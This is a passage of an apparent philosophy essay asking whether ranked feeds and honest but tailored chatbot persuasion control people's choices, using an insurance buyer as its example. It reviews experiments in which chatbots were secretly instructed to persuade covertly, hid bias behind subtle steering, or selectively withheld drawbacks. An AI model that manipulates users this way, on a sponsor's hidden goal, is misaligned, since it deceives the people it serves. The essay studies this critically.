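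In a longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some of the rankings favoured posts that people in both parties would value, and one added news from reliable sources. Together they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. They didn't significantly affect support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. People with the alternative rankings spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences overall. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones, and the full effect may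 be larger.

Both teams designed their own rankings. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm by paying 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks of 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They were also 5.2 points less likely to reduce their use of X. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties didn't change.

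Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and the users who followed them would still see their posts in a chronological feed. This could also explain why the chronological feed had no political effect in the Meta research, since that experiment only switched the algorithm off. The explanation is uncertain because the 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If it is right, switching the algorithm off was not enough to undo its influence.

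So the people who rank a feed, like the nurse in Kiener's story, have enormous control over what someone considers but, on this evidence, only modest control over what she concludes. If Ruth's feed works like these, premise 2 is false for her decision about insurance. But six months is short compared with the years people spend on these platforms, and an average can hide large effects on a few people, as with the gambler and his free spins. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test reliably who changed most, although the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents.

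### Influence that nobody chose

If X's algorithm moved opinion to the right only because conservative posts got more clicks, then on Arrington's account nobody controlled those opinions, because nobody intended them. If the owner had told engineers to favour those posts, X would have been trying to control what people thought. An experiment on users can't distinguish these possibilities. The study of X took place about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. This makes it more plausible that the shift in opinion was an unintended by-product, but doesn't rule out that it was intended.

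Long-run recommenders are harder to classify. The simulated software polarised its users as a means of getting clicks, so their new opinions were not a by-product. It seems fair to hold a company that deploys such a system responsible for what happens, even if it never intended to polarise anyone, because it chose the goal and let the software find the means. Jongepier and Wieland describe a similar case, in which a party paid for extra votes without asking about methods.

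Responsibility isn't the same as control, however. If the platform would have been equally happy with any preference that kept Ruth scrolling, then perhaps it controls how long she scrolls, but it hasn't settled what she believes about care bills in the way the insurer's chatbot settled which policy she bought. A better complaint is that the platform changed what she cares about without considering whether she would accept it, which is close to what Klenk means by calling manipulation careless. (White's value collapse, in which people come to care about whatever the platform counts, could happen in the same way.)

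A platform that has no aim for Ruth's beliefs can later adopt one. Luo and colleagues note that platforms routinely raise the ranking scores of sponsored videos and political messages. Most users would probably not notice the change. This is why some philosophers describe recommendation as a form of power, and why computer scientists have a measure called performative power for how far a platform can change what its users do. Brown argues that because attention is limited, whoever controls what people see has a new kind of social power over them.

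Brown worries that this power affects who people are. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Brown distinguishes wanting something from wanting to want it. Ruth may click on every story about care bills but wish she weren't drawn to them. Her clicks are evidence of the first desire but not the second, so a feed built on clicks will tend to strengthen habits its users would like to lose. Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves, as when someone sees a feed full of houses in the country and wonders whether they really want to stay in the city.

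Brown would therefore like recommenders that users can direct and that explain their recommendations. Being able to direct a feed would make it easier to resist, provided the controls worked better than Meta's "See less" button did for advertisements. Ruth takes the number of stories in her feed about families ruined by care bills as a sign of how common such cases are. An explanation that she was seeing them because she had lingered on one in March would help her understand that the number mostly reflected her own behaviour.

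## Whether arguments fitted to one person can be controlling

If Ruth suspects that the families in the stories were just unlucky, the next story in her feed will address that doubt only by chance. The insurer's chatbot can ask what is bothering her and respond with true information and good reasons. If Faden and Beauchamp are right that persuasion by reasons never controls anyone, the control objection doesn't apply to honest chatbots.

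### What a conversation adds

A chatbot promoting long-term care insurance can find out why someone hesitates, whereas a person writing a leaflet has to guess. When Ruth types that she would rather leave the money to her son, she reveals both an objection and something she cares about. The software can then generate dozens of honest replies and pick the one most likely to persuade someone who has said this. If she still isn't convinced, it can use her answer to work out what was missing and try again. Unlike a leaflet, it can keep trying until she agrees or closes the window.

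Good salespeople have always fitted their arguments to the customer. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives two reasons why the results are usually tolerable. People understand each other well enough to allow for some spin, and they are roughly equal in intelligence and skill with words. A car maker might advertise its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a different one from a more credible organisation, but this will do most buyers little harm. Tarsney thinks AI systems may be able to do much more harm with selectively chosen truths, and that we should hold them to stricter standards than we hold people.

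Experiments can measure how much more persuasive tailored conversations are. The philosophical question is whether even tailoring that always succeeded would amount to control if Ruth heard only good reasons.

### The case for saying the decision is hers

Suppose Ruth buys the policy because it covers a carer, which would let her son keep his job. If it hadn't covered one, an honest chatbot couldn't have told her that it did, and she wouldn't have bought it. Her decision depended on the facts about the policy and on her own values, which is how we would like people to decide. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026), a dissertation about changing people's minds on moral questions, treats offering reasons as an essential way of recognising that someone is a rational agent. If that is right, it would be rather patronising to protect Ruth from good arguments because they might convince her.

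A high success rate doesn't show control either. A maths teacher who proves that there is no largest prime number will convince nearly everyone who follows the proof, but nobody thinks she controls their belief. She couldn't have given them an equally good proof of the opposite, so the mathematics determined which conclusion she could get them to accept. The insurer's chatbot, by contrast, could have persuaded Ruth either to buy the annuity or to buy nothing.

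A defender of the chatbot can answer that insurance, unlike mathematics, has good reasons on both sides, so a reasonable person could go either way and an honest persuader could get either result. Ruth would be responding to reasons in both cases, but that doesn't settle whether she or the insurer decided. If she would respond just as sensibly to either set of reasons, and the insurer picks the set, then her good sense is part of how the insurer gets what it wants.

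### Rational persuasion that can still be wrong

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, challenge the assumption that rational persuasion is always innocent. They describe a core of cases that everyone should accept as rational persuasion, and leave open whether there are others. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, if:

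1. the persuader brings it about that the other person adopts it;
2. the persuader does this only by giving reasons for it;
3. the other person adopts it because they recognise at least some of those reasons; and
4. the persuader intends all of this.

A reason, in this sense, is a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, and the persuader has to state it openly. Threats and bribes don't qualify, because they create a new reason instead of pointing out an existing one. The third condition excludes cases where the persuader succeeds by accident. Suppose a friend rings to tell you that your phone is insecure and you should replace it. You don't care about security, but you notice how bad the call sounds and buy a new phone. Your friend gave you reasons to replace it, but didn't rationally persuade you, because you replaced it for a different reason.

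Mitchell and Douglas then look for features that commonly make coercion or manipulation wrong, such as interfering with someone's autonomy or treating them as less than an equal. They argue that persuasion can meet all four conditions and still have some of these features, and describe three ways this can happen.

One is to tailor what an audience hears. The philosopher Claudia Mills imagined a politician who talks about jobs in a neighbourhood hit by recession and doesn't mention his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian group about that support, but not about his plan to cut AIDS research. Mills thought this was acceptable, since no speech can cover everything and he talks about what each audience cares about most. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the gay and lesbian group may care just as much about medical research, and that he avoids the subject because it would lose him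 votes. The insurer's chatbot also seems to talk about whatever matters to Ruth. We could tell whether it chooses topics for that reason only if something that mattered to her counted against the policy.

Another way to wrong someone is to try to persuade them without the standing to do so. Bertha has just learned she is pregnant and wants time to think about whether to have an abortion. Alice, who hardly knows her, turns up with excellent arguments for one of the options. Alice may be right, but it isn't her place to press the point, particularly so soon. One might say the same about an insurer that discusses what Ruth owes her son, although Ruth did mention him. But this wrong doesn't depend on control, because Alice oversteps even if Bertha ignores her.

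The last way is to use true evidence to support a false conclusion. Daphne has seen that the corner shop is closed and wants Charles to think it is open. She truthfully tells him that it is normally open at this time and that the hours posted in its window include the current time. Similarly, the chatbot might tell Ruth that her premium would have stayed the same for the past ten years, although the insurer has already decided to raise it in January. The obvious complaint here is that Ruth ends up with a false belief.

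Tailoring is the most important of these for the control objection, because it can give a persuader a choice of conclusions. *A Too Intimate Internet* (Mitchell, 2024) explains how tailoring can mislead people even when every argument is sound. Peter, an honest candidate, sends each voter only the arguments from his case that are likely to convince them. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people in a conversation normally assume the others are giving as much information as its purpose requires. If you tell a driver that the station is at the end of the next road, but don't mention that one-way traffic makes it impossible to drive there, you have misled him without saying anything false. Peter's voters likewise assume they have seen more or less his whole case.

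Peter might say that he had to be brief. Mitchell answers that Peter's campaign is no briefer than one that sends everybody everything, since Peter's fills the space by repeating the same few arguments. Brevity is an even weaker excuse for a chatbot that talks to Ruth for 40 minutes. But Mitchell's argument depends on what people assume, and most voters probably know that candidates leave out whatever doesn't help them. They are less likely to realise that their neighbours are hearing a rather different description of the same candidate.

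### Blaming the online environment

Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, accepts that rational persuasion can do harm but mostly blames the environment where it happens. Someone who looks online for a healthier diet may find one camp that judges diets by their effect on LDL cholesterol and another that prefers the ratio of triglycerides to HDL. Both cite scientific studies. She can't tell which measure matters more, so she may change her diet for the reasons given by whichever camp she happens to read first.

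Mitchell and Douglas ask whether the persuader has the standing to persuade. Marin adds that we should ask whether the reader has the standing to decide such a technical question alone. The problem, for Marin, is that social media encourages people to trust their own reasoning on subjects they lack the skills to judge. Marin advises readers to stay agnostic about the cholesterol debate and eat whatever their doctor recommends.

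This describes well what can go wrong in a feed, but it fits Ruth's chat less well. The insurer's software selects what she hears to serve a purpose, whereas she may read about one diet before another by accident. She also can't leave the whole decision to an expert, because no expert can tell her how much her son's career is worth to her, and the first one she finds may well be a chatbot.

### Ten true considerations

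Suppose exactly ten facts bear on Ruth's decision, and she gives each the weight shown here. Facts with positive weights count in favour of buying the policy.

| For buying | Weight | Against buying | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would pay for a carer, so her son could keep his job | +5 | The insurer can raise the premium, and she loses her cover if she stops paying | −4 |
| It covers care at home | +3 | She may never need long-term care | −3 |
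| The same policy will cost more if she waits | +2 | It costs $3,000 a year | −2 |
| The insurer pays most claims promptly | +2 | It pays nothing for the first 90 days of care | −2 |
| She can cancel within 30 days | +1 | It stops paying after three years | −2 |

The ten facts add up to zero, so if Ruth considers them all, she could reasonably go either way. But suppose she hears only three. A system set to sell the policy gives her the top three facts on the left, which add up to +10, and she buys it. If the same system is set to talk her out of it, it gives her the top three on the right, which add up to −9, and she doesn't buy it. In both cases, everything she hears is true and relevant, and she weighs it by her own values. If a person had chosen the facts and intended her to decide because of them, both conversations would meet Mitchell and Douglas's four conditions.

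Much of this effect comes from telling Ruth only one side, which any leaflet can do. Someone who knew nothing about her and picked three of the five favourable facts at random would score 7.8 on average. If she started neutral, any three would persuade her to buy the policy. If she started 9 points against buying, only two of the ten possible sets of three would score more than 9, so a random choice would succeed one time in five. A system that knew her weights would succeed every time, so tailoring matters most with people who are hard to convince.

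The example also shows how someone can control a decision by giving only reasons. If Ruth had all ten facts and weighed them the same way in any order, nobody could change her decision by choosing which ones to mention. A persuader who relies on reasons alone can steer her only by leaving some out. (Putting a fact first may give it more influence, but that doesn't make it a better reason.) Faden and Beauchamp's claim is therefore too strong, because persuasion by reasons can control someone when the persuader has relevant reasons that the other person lacks and can choose which ones to share.

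Real decisions involve more than ten considerations, and nobody can attend to all of them, so every adviser has to select. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that even a nudge that only informs people might manipulate them through its choice of information. It matters whether the adviser selects what would help Ruth decide or what would get her to buy. Selection by itself can't be the problem, or every short answer would be suspect.

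### What Ruth would need to know

Ruth might be able to correct for the selection if she knew how the chatbot chose the facts. To see how much difference this makes, suppose she thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. A good policy has seven facts in its favour and three against it, and a bad one has three in its favour and seven against. She then hears three facts, all favourable.

If an adviser had picked three facts at random, all three would be favourable in 35 of the 120 possible selections for a good policy and in one for a bad policy, so Ruth should be about 97% confident that the policy is good. But if the chatbot always picks three favourable facts, she would have heard them whether the policy was good or bad, and she should still be 50% confident.

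She therefore first needs to know the chatbot's goal. Knowing it won't tell her what the drawbacks are, but it stops her from taking the chatbot's silence about them as a sign that there are few.

Suppose she also knows that there are five facts on each side, as in the table, and that the chatbot chose the three favourable ones that weigh most with her. The weakest of the three is worth 2 points, so she can work out that the two favourable facts it left out are worth at most 2 points each. But she can't work out anything about the weight of the five unfavourable facts, so she has to ask for them or get them from someone else.

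A rival system with the opposite goal would help a lot. If it told her its three strongest facts, she would have six facts with a total of +1, very close to the true balance. Where there is no rival, the defensive AI systems Tarsney proposes, which add missing context to what other systems write, could help in the same way.

Tarsney would treat an AI system's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. This test works well when the full set of reasons clearly favours one side. For instance, if the drawbacks in the table were twice as serious, the same three favourable facts would lead Ruth to buy a policy she would reject if she knew everything. But when the reasons balance, she could endorse either choice, so the test counts neither conversation as manipulative, even though the system's goal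 determined what she did.

### Leaving out what might mislead

Persuaders sometimes leave information out because they think the other person would misunderstand it, which is a more respectable motive. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob doubt her position, but she thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention them.

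Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

1. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something.
2. She believes that it is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate evidence that he might take to count against it.
4. She deliberately withholds that evidence because she thinks it could mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect this.

Breakey argues that Anna fails to respect Bob's autonomy in three ways. Bob never agreed to a discussion on these terms. Anna relies on her own judgement of the evidence instead of letting him use his. And she interferes with more than the accuracy of one belief, because people value working things out for themselves as part of running their own lives. Her tactic also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it wouldn't work if Bob understood it. If she told him she was leaving out facts he might find important,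 he would ask what they were. Ruth would probably ask too if she learned that there were five drawbacks.

Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Breakey's test gives only a pass or a fail, but the effect of disclosure could plausibly be a matter of degree, since some persuasion would still partly work after it was disclosed.

Anna could say that Bob ended up with a true belief and could have looked up the facts himself. Breakey answers that good results don't usually excuse ignoring someone's consent, and that Bob didn't know there was anything to look up. Anna could also point out that we put up with catchy jingles and attractive models in advertisements, which don't appeal to reason. Breakey replies that people can step back from a jingle and think more objectively, but Anna has interfered with Bob's thinking itself.

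This reply matters for how well Ruth can resist. The usual advice to somebody under pressure from a salesperson, to go home and think it over, works against flattery or a false deadline because the effect wears off. But if Ruth goes home with only the three favourable facts, she will get +10 however carefully she thinks about them, unless thinking leads her to look for what is missing.

The insurer's chatbot doesn't meet Breakey's second condition, because nobody at the insurer has to believe that the policy is better for Ruth than the annuity. So its persuasion isn't, strictly speaking, rational manipulation. But that hardly seems a defence if withholding evidence is wrong even for people who sincerely believe their conclusion.

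### The teacher, the doctor and the salesperson

Many people we trust fit their reasons to the listener. A good physics teacher who learns that a pupil thinks heavy objects always fall faster will choose a demonstration that addresses that mistake. She leaves out most of the complications, but she is trying to make the pupil better at judging such questions, and she would be glad if he found a flaw in her argument.

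A doctor also adapts to the patient. She might tell a violinist about a small risk of numb fingers that she would barely mention to someone else. Because she needs the patient's informed consent, she should mention this risk even if it might put him off the treatment she thinks is best. Breakey thinks doctors can still be in an ambiguous position, because a patient may expect them to stick to medical science or to raise anything they think he would find relevant. Rational manipulation is possible where those expectations conflict.

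According to Breakey, ordinary sales talk isn't rational manipulation because customers have every reason to expect one side of the story. They don't expect a car salesperson to make the case for a rival's car, for example. But if the salesperson is your best friend, you might reasonably expect them to tell you about a problem with the gearbox.

Chatbots can move between these roles easily. Ruth might ask an assistant to explain her pension statement on Monday and describe her symptoms to it on Tuesday. If it starts to sell her insurance on Wednesday, she may still listen as she would to a teacher or a doctor. A clear label would help because she would then expect a sales pitch. In the example, that would lower her confidence in the policy from 97% to 50%, but she would still lack the missing facts. Human salespeople also have limits that give their customers some protection. A salesperson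 gets tired, forgets things and usually has only a few pitches, and some customers won't respond to any of them.

### Who is in control when software chooses the words

Arrington's account requires a controller to intend the outcome, and Mitchell and Douglas's fourth condition requires a persuader to intend to give reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, so it isn't obvious who, if anyone, controls or rationally persuades Ruth.

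The insurer intends to sell Ruth a policy, but it may not intend her to buy it *because of reasons*. Suppose it told the software to sell as many policies as possible, and honest arguments happened to work best on Ruth. The software might have used flattery on a lonelier customer. Given that instruction, the insurer doesn't clearly meet Mitchell and Douglas's fourth condition, even though every sentence Ruth read gave her a reason. This weakens the defence that the insurer was only persuading her rationally.

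Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that accounts based on an intention to trick people miss cases where nobody intends the trick. For example, a website that automatically keeps whichever design sells most may trick customers in a way its owner never intended. Klenk suggests that we can judge whether an influence is careless about reasons by looking at what it is for, without asking about anyone's state of mind. On this view, if the chatbot mentions Ruth's son because mentioning sons sells policies, its influence is manipulative, even though her son's career is an excellent reason to buy.

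Klenk's view identifies a real difference between the chatbot and a good adviser, though it may seem harsh when the chatbot has told Ruth only useful truths. The adviser would still give Ruth a good reason if a bad one worked better, whereas the chatbot would give her the bad one.

In an earlier chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) starts from the person on the receiving end. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. Klenk argues that Othello would have been just as manipulated if Iago had been a machine, and that he could still complain of manipulation if the belief had been true. On this account, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so we don't have to decide whether software has intentions. But to apply the account to Ruth, we would already need to know whether it is unjust to select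 her reasons for her, which is the point in dispute.

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson take another approach in their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection. They propose that something counts as manipulation only if it happens partly *because* it tends to influence people in the way it does. They imagine Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and makes her anxious, but it surely doesn't manipulate her. Its resemblance to a crack has nothing to do with people's fear of cracks. Facebook's advertising algorithm picks an advertisement because of how the user is likely to respond, so it meets the condition whether or not the algorithm has intentions.

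They also consider the view that machines can't literally manipulate anyone, but that talking as if they can might help us think about who is responsible for the harm and how to reduce it.

A similar condition could replace intention in Arrington's definition of control. The chatbot produces its sentences because similar ones tend to sell policies, which is enough to distinguish it from the mud. But control also requires somebody who could have chosen a different result. In Ruth's case that is the insurer, because it sets the goal. Suppose instead that an assistant came to favour insurance because users gave higher ratings to answers that made them feel safe. It might influence Ruth just as strongly, but the developer could be responsible without having controlled her decision. The same is true of a feed that shifts opinions by accident.

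An outside auditor faces this problem in practice, because a transcript doesn't show a chatbot's intentions. *ASSERT* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing AI systems, therefore defines deception in conversation without mentioning intent. The auditor compares what the system conveys with the facts and documents supplied for the audit. Ruth's three favourable facts would probably pass this check, unless the chatbot presented the question as settled. To detect the selection, the auditor would also need to know what the chatbot would have told Ruth if its goal had been different.

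### When the objection applies

The control objection applies to honest, tailored arguments when three things are true:

1. Whoever sets the goal could have got this person to decide differently by having the system give her other true reasons.
2. She lacks considerations that would have mattered to her, and can't easily get them before she decides.
3. She hasn't accepted being influenced that strongly.

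The first two conditions come in degrees, as control does. The maths teacher doesn't meet the first, because she has no proof of the opposite conclusion. An assistant that took Ruth through all ten facts wouldn't meet the second, even if she then bought the policy. The insurer might not meet it either if Ruth spent her 30-day cancellation period talking to an independent adviser. Someone who asks a chatbot to talk her into going to the gym, knowing how good it is at this, has accepted the influence.

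The employer's pension chatbot meets the first condition, because it could have got just as many employees to pay off their mortgages instead. Whether it meets the second depends on what the employees heard. If they heard only the case for pensions, the selection of reasons could explain the result. If they heard both cases in full and still followed whichever one their employer had picked, something besides those reasons must have made the difference, perhaps their trust in the adviser. In that case, the employer could no longer defend itself by saying it had only given them good arguments.

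## What experiments show about conversational AI and personalised arguments

Researchers have run large experiments on real chatbots, measuring two effects that are easy to confuse. The first is how much a conversation with a chatbot changes what people think or do, compared with a conversation about something neutral. The second is how much tailoring adds, which researchers usually estimate by comparing a chatbot that has information about the person with one that doesn't. A chatbot could be very persuasive even if tailoring added nothing.

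In most of the experiments on opinion, people rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended up 10 points higher than in the comparison group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK were asked to rate a political statement, discuss it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%.

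The size of the effect depended much on how the model was instructed, trained and used. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training had effects 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose from at least 12 replies at every turn, much as the insurer's chatbot does with Ruth. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.

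Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with professional and competitive persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they did not do significantly better afterwards.

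The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human persuader. This is the most useful figure for judging whether the AI controlled people's views. It shows a lot of influence for a conversation of about 14 minutes. But more than half of the opponents who talked to the AI still didn't support the position, so even a system that beats world champions didn't largely control the outcome. The persuaders also argued only for positions that the debaters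 had picked, so we can't tell whether the AI could have moved the same people as far in the opposite direction.

### Donations and purchases

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money away, because earlier work they cite had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by just under 7. Participants were giving away real money, but at most £1, so the result doesn't show whether the AI could get Ruth to commit $3,000 a year.

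Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to her case. They asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to choose one from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored".

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
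|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% |

About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Using a chatbot made little difference to that choice unless the researchers had told it to persuade. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's success, and without them only 22% of the people it tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. The models often praised the sponsored books, but the best predictor of success was how they treated the other books. They added caveats to those books or described them in flat, unappealing terms.

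This is the strongest experimental evidence for premise 2, because the sponsored books were picked by a draw and the chatbot would have promoted whichever books were drawn. Out of every 100 people, about 34 more chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted those books than when it only showed them first. But many of these readers may not have minded which book they got, like the drivers who follow a navigation app because they don't mind which road they take. When offered a dollar in place of their book, only about a third of participants kept the book. The chatbot's task was also easier than the insurer's. Each search returned five books that matched the request, one of them sponsored, so the chatbot never had to promote the same book to everyone.

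### When the subject rarely comes up

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation that the persuader needed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

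For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The remaining group used the ordinary assistant and finished with a chat about autumn.

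The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by about 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

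The covert arguments had little effect mainly because the assistant rarely had an opening to make them. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the assistant typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments moved the people they reached by only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

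A company that wanted to control opinion through a general assistant would therefore face a problem that the insurer doesn't, since Ruth opened the chat to talk about insurance. The company could tell the assistant to argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even this restrained version made people slightly more inclined to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

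The open conversation is a better model of Ruth's chat. It turned some supporters of basic income against the policy and some opponents towards it, though supporters moved about twice as far. Still, a shift of 21 points leaves most people on the side where they started, and the researchers chose this issue partly because few Americans have firm views about it. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of tailoring, because it didn't compare assistants that had information about the person with assistants that didn't.

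### How much tailoring adds

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment that seemed to show that tailoring mattered a great deal. In it, 900 people held ten-minute debates with either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to defend. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

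The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained that this was a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher when GPT-4 had the information, but the plausible range runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the debates are consistent with a large benefit from tailoring and also with none.

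The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. Some of their models received the person's opinion and written reasons for it. Others were trained using this information and nine further facts, such as education and party. On average, personal information added 0.43 points to a conversation's effect, and no method added more than 1 point. This result gives little support to the suggestion in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that tailoring might achieve more in a conversation than in a single message.

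Tailoring an argument to a person can even make it less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city that was planning a flood barrier and asked 407 people whether to approve the risk budget that experts recommended. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for half of the participants it explained them with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. These analogies made a chatbot with a neutral tone less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Praise and emojis also made it less persuasive, although a chatbot that used both analogies and emojis was about as persuasive as one that used neither. None of these changes detectably affected how many people rejected the budget.

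Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a much larger benefit. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies, discuss the ranking with a chatbot, and rank the companies again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. It used the same evidence in every conversation, but for half the participants it connected that evidence to their values and to circumstances such as their income, age and household. In this group, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. This group also moved further towards the chatbot's ranking. Matching the chatbot's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

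Participants could read the case for and against each company throughout the conversation, so the chatbot didn't persuade them by withholding those facts. It seems to have made some of the facts feel more relevant to their lives. A good adviser does this too, but wouldn't pick the conclusion first. The experiment rotated through all six possible rankings, and the chatbot found personal reasons for whichever one it was assigned.

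That result is worrying for anyone who thinks honest persuasion can't control people, but it has limits. Four in ten people who heard tailored arguments kept their original ranking. Nobody invested any money, and tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment also can't show how many people would have changed their ranking just by thinking about it again.

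### Why the studies disagree

The four experiments that varied tailoring within a conversation differ in almost every respect.

| Experiment | What the tailored chatbot knew | What the untailored chatbot did | Added effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | Six facts, such as age and politics | Debated without those facts | Odds of agreement 49% higher, possibly by chance |
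| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | Held the conversation without them | 0.43 points |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work or studies, and hobbies | Gave the same arguments without analogies | About 7 points *less* persuasive in a neutral tone |
| Rahman and colleagues | Circumstances and values | Used the same evidence, having read each person's ranking and reasons | 24 points more people changed their ranking |

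The relevance of a personal detail to the decision seems to matter more than the detail itself. Being a keen gardener gives you no reason to vote for or against a flood budget, and the analogies made the chatbot's answers about 21 words longer without adding an argument. A person's income and age are relevant to which shares they should own. Ruth's remark about her son is also relevant to whether she should buy the policy, so the investment experiment is probably the better guide to her chat.

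Some of the enthusiasm for tailoring came from experiments without a proper comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion, in which tailoring looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included people whose chatbot didn't tailor its answers, and found no significant difference between them and the people whose chatbot did. The book experiment has a similar limitation. Readers chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot did more to link sponsored books to their tastes. But the experiment left this to the models, which may have done it more with readers who had already shown an interest.

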